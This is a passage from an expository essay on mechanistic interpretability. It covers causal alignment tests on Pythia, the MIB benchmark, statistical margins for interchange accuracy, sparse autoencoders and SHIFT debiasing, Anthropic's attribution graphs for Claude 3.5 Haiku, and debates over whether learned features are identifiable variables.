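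The other task was predicting names, as in the GPT-2 circuit, with Pythia language models. The algorithm has one variable, the order in which the two names appear. With a flexible map, Sutter and colleagues got perfect accuracy on models with random weights, at every size from 31 million to 410 million parameters. They could also align the algorithm, less accurately, with the trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learned the task. The largest model started to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map was nearly perfect from the start of training. Rotations were nearly perfect only on the fully trained model, and their accuracy over training followed a similar trend to the model's own.

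### Restricting the map, or changing the prompts

The last result is a good argument for restricting the map, since an unrestricted map may find variables that aren't there. A rotation can't do much computing of its own, so a high score is more likely to reflect the network. But restricting the map to rotations assumes that networks store variables as directions. Sutter and colleagues cite several studies that found variables stored in other ways, which a restricted map may miss. Researchers had the same argument about probes, which are small models trained to read information out of a network's activations, and never agreed on how complex a probe should be. One compromise is to report how accuracy rises with the complexity of the map. In the Pythia experiments, simpler maps became sufficient as training went on, and this trend is informative even though the final scores all look alike.

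Another reply is to require an alignment to work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, and describe this as an extreme form of overfitting. Finding such a map can also be hard. For the matching task, they tried an algorithm that copies the first object and does everything else in one step. Accuracy stayed around 50 per cent with every type of map, which they attribute to the map still being too simple. But testing on held-out examples of the same kind as the training examples isn't strict enough, because maps fitted to random networks also scored highly on such examples. Wu and colleagues used more demanding tests, which changed the bracket, the surrounding text and the form of the answer. A flexible map that passed such tests on a trained network and failed them on a random one would be much harder to dismiss.

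Méloux and colleagues consider accepting several explanations. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which posit different basic quantities but make the same predictions. If two algorithms lead to the same predictions for every intervention that matters to us, we may not need to choose between them. But to disable a behaviour, we need to know which neurons to disable, and two mappings that pass the same swap tests may identify different ones. Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity can settle such cases, because the explanation with one more node may be the right one. They suggest stricter tests that account for all of a network's states, including those that an explanation omits.

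### A common benchmark

Because so many tests are possible, researchers also need to compare methods on the same ones. Aaron Mueller and colleagues published the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) for this purpose in 2025. It has two tracks and covers four tasks and five models.

The circuit track scores methods for finding the components and connections that matter for a task. Methods similar to edge attribution patching and Edge Pruning did best. The other track scores methods for finding the variables of a given algorithm in a model's activations. DAS did best there, while features learned without labels were no better than single neurons.

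DAS had an advantage in the second track because it trains on the same kind of swaps that the test uses. The comparison is still fair for someone who already has an algorithm in mind and wants to find its variables, but it gives little evidence about which method would help someone who doesn't yet know which variables to look for.

### Attaching a margin of error

Most studies report interchange intervention accuracy as a single number, without saying how much it might change with another sample of swaps. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) treats the score as an average over two stated distributions, one of inputs and one of interventions. The second needs to be stated because it affects how severe the tests are, and therefore what the score means. Tests are much more severe when each variable has a 50 per cent chance of being swapped than when the chance is 10 per cent, so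 the same explanation can score differently.

For n swaps chosen in advance, each scored between 0 and 1, the true average lies within

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the measured one with probability at least 1 − δ. With 1,000 swaps and 95 per cent confidence, the margin is about 0.043. If the scores of 0.90 and 0.86 for Alpaca's boundary algorithms had each come from 1,000 swaps, their intervals would overlap. Those scores were also the highest across many layers and tokens, so they probably benefited from luck, and a proper interval would have to correct for the selection.

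The formula no longer applies if researchers check the results as they come in and stop when they like them. Asiaee instead uses a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true value with the stated probability. In the simplest version, the margin after 1,000 swaps grows to about 0.095. A more complicated version, which takes advantage of scores that vary little, needed 10 to 30 times fewer swaps in Asiaee's experiments.

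Researchers may also want to concentrate on swaps that seem likely to fail. This would normally bias the average, so Asiaee weights each result to compensate. If a type of swap comes up three times as often as in the stated distribution, each instance counts a third as much. Some swaps always come from the stated distribution, which keeps the weights from becoming too large.

Asiaee applied the method to simplified versions of image classifiers and to circuits for GPT-2's name task. The method confirmed some high scores, but some apparent differences between methods were too small for the data to support. These guarantees cover only sampling error. A flexible map that scores nearly 100 per cent on an untrained Pythia model would also have a narrow interval close to 1, so researchers still have to justify their choice of map separately.

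## Professions and capital cities: causal graphs over learned features

Wu and colleagues had to hypothesize an algorithm before they could look for it in Alpaca. Without such a hypothesis, a researcher who wants to draw a causal graph of a network needs another way to choose its variables. Weather records have labelled variables, such as air pressure and storms, but a network has only thousands of unlabelled numbers. Individual neurons often make poor nodes, although they are the obvious choice, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things, and an arrow from such a neuron to the output explains little.

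### More concepts than neurons

A likely reason is superposition, which means that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over several of them. Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to represent three concepts. It can give each one a direction, 120° apart:

- nurses: (1, 0)
- Texas: (−0.5, 0.87)
- rhymes: (−0.5, −0.87)

The first neuron responds to all three concepts and the second to two of them. Later layers can still tell the concepts apart, as long as they rarely occur together.

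A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that looks for such directions. It rewrites an activation vector x as

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Each vᵢ is a fixed direction, called a feature, and fᵢ is how active that feature is. On any one token, most of the fᵢ are zero. The vector b is constant, and ε is the error, the part of x that the features miss. Training makes the following sum as small as possible:

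(squared length of ε) + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term rewards accuracy, the second rewards using few features, and λ sets the balance between them. Nobody specifies in advance which concepts the autoencoder should learn.

In the example, suppose the features are the three directions above, and each fᵢ is the dot product of x and vᵢ, with negative results replaced by zero. For x = (1, 0), the dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so only the nurse feature is active and there is no error. If nurses and Texas occur together, x is (0.5, 0.87) and the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The nurse and Texas features are both active, but at half strength, so the error is half of x.

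People label the features afterwards by reading the texts that activate them most. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on the small language model Pythia-70M. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many features as there are numbers in an activation vector. Crowdworkers found these features significantly easier to interpret than neurons.

### Scoring nodes and arrows

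Marks and colleagues replace each activation vector in the network with the sum above. The sum includes the error, so it equals x and the output stays the same. But each fᵢ is now a node that we can intervene on. Setting it to zero subtracts fᵢvᵢ from the activation and leaves the other features unchanged. The errors become nodes too, although nobody can interpret them.

A node's score is the change in a metric m under activation patching between two inputs, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". For these inputs, m could be the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". There are far too many features to patch one at a time, so Marks and colleagues estimate the change using gradients, as edge attribution patching does. They multiply the change in the node's value by how fast m changes with that value.

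The estimate can fail when the relation isn't a straight line. Suppose m stays constant until a feature's activation passes 1, then rises by 1 for each further unit. Moving the feature from 0 to 3 raises m by 2, but the slope at 0 is zero, so the estimate is zero. Marks and colleagues therefore average the slope over ten points between the two values. Here seven of the ten points have a slope of 1, which gives an estimate of 0.7 × 3 = 2.1.

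An arrow from an earlier node u to a later node d gets the score

(slope of m in d) × (direct slope of d in u) × (change in u)

To find the direct slope, they hold every node between u and d constant, much as path patching does. Suppose u rises by 2, each unit of u directly raises d by 0.5, and each unit of d raises m by 3. The arrow from u to d then scores 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3. They keep the nodes and arrows whose scores exceed chosen thresholds in absolute value.

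Marks and colleagues tested the graphs on sentences in which the verb has to agree with its subject. About 100 nodes explained most of Pythia-70M's performance, while explaining half took about 1,500 neurons. For Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, the figures were 500 and 50,000. The comparison favors the features because the graphs also contain error nodes, each of which counts as one node but is a whole vector. Performance fell sharply when Marks and colleagues removed the error nodes from the residual stream.

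### Professors and nurses

A harder test was to use such a graph to change a model. Marks and colleagues trained classifiers on top of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B to distinguish professors from nurses using short biographies. In the training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so a classifier could get every answer right by recognising profession, gender or any mixture of the two.

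They drew a feature graph for each classifier and looked at what each feature responded to. They then set to zero the features they judged irrelevant, such as those that promote female-associated words in biographies of women. This method, which they call SHIFT, removed 55 of the 67 features in Pythia's graph and 43 of the 46 in Gemma's. As an optional last step, they retrained the classifier's final layer on the same biased data.

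They then tested the classifiers on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the person's profession and the percentage that matched the person's gender (counting "nurse" as "woman"). A classifier that ignores gender would score about 50 on the second measure.

| | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender |
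|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 |
| Random features deleted | 61.8 | 87.5 | 67.3 | 82.3 |
| Neurons chosen with balanced data deleted | 75.5 | 73.2 | 65.1 | 84.3 |
| Features chosen with balanced data deleted | 88.5 | 54.3 | 80.8 | 53.7 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 90.2 | 50.1 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 |
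| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 95.0 | 50.6 |

With retraining, SHIFT did about as well as a classifier trained on balanced data, without using any balanced data itself. Accuracy on the group each classifier handled worst rose from 24.4 to 89.0 per cent for Pythia and from 18.2 to 92.9 per cent for Gemma. Retraining on the biased data didn't restore the reliance on gender, presumably because little information about gender was left for the final layer to use.

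Deleting neurons worked much worse, even though Marks and colleagues chose them using labels from the balanced data. The neurons that carried the most information about gender also helped to identify the profession. Vig and colleagues' neurons may have had a similar problem. The best alternative to SHIFT was the concept bottleneck, which classifies a text using only its similarity to a list of chosen concepts. On Gemma, it did better than SHIFT without retraining, but not better than SHIFT with retraining.

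The result is impressive, but it depends on someone recognising the unwanted signal. People had to judge that gender shouldn't matter, just as a doctor has to supply the fact that stone size was set before the operation. Gender is easy to spot in a list of features, but a reader might miss something subtler, such as a difference in how two websites format their biographies. The result also doesn't show that each feature is a real variable in the network. The deleted features only need to carry, as a group, most of the information about gender and little of what the classifier needs to identify the profession.

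### The capital of the state containing Dallas

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) applied a similar approach to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024. They gave it the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". The model might first work out that Dallas is in Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence.

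The method comes from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). A sparse autoencoder describes an activation, but not the step that computes the next one. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a transcoder, whose features predict an MLP's output from its input. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The version for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

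Substituting these features for the MLPs gives a replacement model, which is a rough copy of the original. For an 18-layer test model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original only half the time, on prompts that the original got right without being very confident. To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add error nodes, which supply whatever the features missed, and fix the attention patterns at their values in the original run. With these corrections, the copy gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, though it may compute that output through different steps.

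With attention fixed, the direct effects between features are linear. An arrow's weight is the activation of the feature it starts from multiplied by a fixed connection strength, and the input to any feature is the sum of the weights of the arrows into it. The attribution graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt, so most of them have to be removed.

Suppose a feature that promotes "Austin" gets an input of 2 from Texas features, 1.5 from features that promote capitals in general, and 0.5 from an error node. Texas then supplies 50 per cent of the input. If Dallas supplies 80 per cent of the input to Texas, its influence along this path is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent. If A is the table of all these shares, the influence along every path is

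A + A² + A³ + …

where Aⁿ covers the paths with n arrows. (The shares use absolute values, so features that suppress the answer count as influential too.) Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes that account for roughly 80 per cent of the influence on the output. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 arrows. They then group related features by hand.

For the Dallas prompt, the graph contains a path from Dallas to Texas to "Austin", and another from "capital" to "Austin" through features that promote the names of capital cities. There is also evidence of a shortcut directly from Dallas to "Austin".

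### Swapping Texas for California

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by intervening on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active, but the features that promote capitals hardly changed. The model then named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that promote capitals, the model gave answers that weren't capitals.

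They then ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found the features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked with other places, but some that weren't US states needed a stronger intervention.

This resembles replacing the partial sum in the network that adds three numbers, but it is a less strict test because the researchers also chose the strength of the intervention. A strong enough intervention towards California might produce "Sacramento" even if the state had played no part in the original answer, just as ROME could override a fact by editing almost any layer. The Dallas experiment makes it less likely that the state played no part, since suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and changed the answer to another state's capital.

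Some of the other checks are weaker than they look, because each intervention covers a range of layers, and within that range the method guarantees that the features respond as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's final output.

In broader tests, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of deleting the first feature in the original model. The overall patterns of change in the replacement and original models were similar one layer after an intervention, but the differences grew over later layers. The graphs are therefore better at predicting which features will respond than how strongly.

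The tests have to be interventions because an attribution graph covers a single run. Nothing varies in one run, so there are no correlations or independencies to check against the Causal Markov Condition. Across many prompts, the condition could fail because of the error nodes. They have no incoming arrows in the graph, but they depend on the input, so two errors can share a cause that the graph omits.

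### A quarter of the prompts

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even those capture only a small part of what the model does.

Many of the failures come from fixing the attention patterns. When Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph shows that it says "B" because of features on the option marked B. The graph doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as the right answer, because that step works by directing attention. In another case, someone used scrambled spelling to ask for malware. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace why the model refused.

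Later work addresses the first problem. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns in terms of pairs of interacting features and adds this information to the graphs. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) introduces ACC++, which finds the signals that make a head attend from one token to another. ACC++ needs only one run of the model and no replacement model or patching.

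Other researchers can now check the method. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library for drawing attribution graphs of models whose weights are public. A report on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, presents replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI. But nobody seems to have published a comparable success rate for the more capable models released since, so the figure of a quarter describes one small model from 2024.

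### Are the features the right variables?

The features change with the size of the transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" but found no feature that was active on all of them, and larger transcoders gave even narrower features. A general feature can also fail to activate on cases that have their own narrow features. For example, a feature for American cities may be inactive for New York and Los Angeles. Grouping features by hand hides these problems in the final graph, but the groups then depend on the researcher. There is also little evidence that features match the variables of known algorithms, since in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark they were no better than neurons for locating such variables.

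In the 2026 paper *Position*, Shruti Joshi and colleagues argue that low reconstruction error and sparsity don't single out one set of features. Suppose a model's training texts include restaurant reviews in which praise is always about the food, and that praise and food have perpendicular directions and always occur at strength 1. Two separate features would add 1 + 1 = 2 to the sparsity term. A single feature pointing halfway between the two directions would reconstruct the activation just as well and add only √2, or about 1.41, so training favours the merged feature. If a later review praises the service, that feature will still be partly active, which would mislead someone who had labelled it "food".

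Joshi and colleagues use Pearl's three kinds of question to sort out what researchers can claim about a feature or a circuit. Their example is a model's refusal to answer harmful requests.

- Association: if some activations predict refusal, we can conclude that information about refusal is present in that layer, but not that the model uses it.
- Intervention: if changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, they affect refusal under the conditions tested. We can't conclude that they are the only mechanism, or that they will work against new attacks.
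- Counterfactual: for one prompt that got past the model's safeguards, we can ask which change would have made it refuse. The answer need not apply to any other prompt.

A label that predicts when a feature is active is evidence of the first kind only. The Sacramento experiment is evidence of the second kind. So is successful steering, which shows that a direction can control the output but not that the model normally uses it. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, about half could be read as stronger than their evidence allowed. Joshi and colleagues attribute this more to unsettled terminology than to unreliable findings, since researchers in the field may use a word like "encodes" out of habit.

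They also say that counterfactual claims are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic about single activations, since we can change one and rerun the network on the same prompt. The harder problem is working out what the activation represents, which rerunning the network doesn't show.

### Variables we can identify

Joshi and colleagues turn to causal representation learning for that problem. Researchers in this field assume that unobserved variables, such as sentiment and topic, produce the data, and they study when those variables can be recovered. They usually aim to identify the variables up to order and scale, so that any two solutions that fit equally well contain the same variables, except that they may be reordered or rescaled. This generally requires data in which the variables change separately.

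The sparse shift autoencoder learns from pairs of texts that differ in an unknown set of concepts. It provably recovers the concepts that changed if the differences are varied enough. If praise and food always change together, it can't separate them, but researchers can use the theory to decide which texts to collect next.

How precisely we need to identify features depends on the task. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering may need only a group of related features, while editing a fact requires the individual ones. By this standard, Marks and colleagues needed only to separate gender as a whole from profession. It didn't matter whether the 55 deleted features would split or merge in another autoencoder, as long as the researchers found the whole group.

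The argument for identifiable variables would be much stronger if they worked better in practice. To test this, one could train an ordinary sparse autoencoder and a sparse shift autoencoder on the same model, use each to control the model's behaviour, and compare how often they fail when the kind of text changes. The extra theory would be justified if the sparse shift autoencoder failed less often, and mainly where its assumptions no longer held.

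### Judging a graph by what it can do

Neel Nanda and colleagues proposed a more pragmatic standard in 2025. As Joshi and colleagues describe it, researchers should choose tasks where success would bring them closer to their real goal, and judge a method by the model's behaviour on those tasks rather than by internal measures such as sparsity. By this standard, the biography classifier succeeded because it stopped relying on gender, whether or not its graph was correct.

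Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one task justifies confidence elsewhere only if it rules out explanations that would work on that task but fail on others. They note that classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features have failed when the data changed. The warning is fair, but a pragmatist can test on changed data, as Marks and colleagues did with their balanced biographies. However, a company worried about a rare and dangerous behaviour may have no examples of it to test on, and then it needs some other reason to trust the method.

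The pragmatic view would gain support if methods chosen for their results on such tasks kept working in new settings, even when their features changed from one training run to the next. It would lose support if they often failed there while methods with identifiable variables did not. For now, the results on the biographies support the pragmatic view, because they are the clearest practical success in this line of work and did not require a unique set of features.

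In 2025, Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi made the more ambitious argument that neural networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract and understand. If so, how well an explanation fits a network is a matter of fact, not just of usefulness. They want explanations to describe causal mechanisms and to be falsifiable, and they regard the existence of such explanations as a conjecture the field depends on.

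Agreement between independent methods would be good evidence for this view. If autoencoders of different sizes and transcoders trained from different starting points all led to the same few variables, those variables would probably belong to the network and not to the method. The "during" features count against this, as do the many rival circuits that Méloux and colleagues found in one tiny network. Correctly predicting the results of experiments that weren't used to build a graph could also support it. For example, someone could use Texas and California to choose the strength of the intervention, then predict the model's answer for each of the other 48 states.
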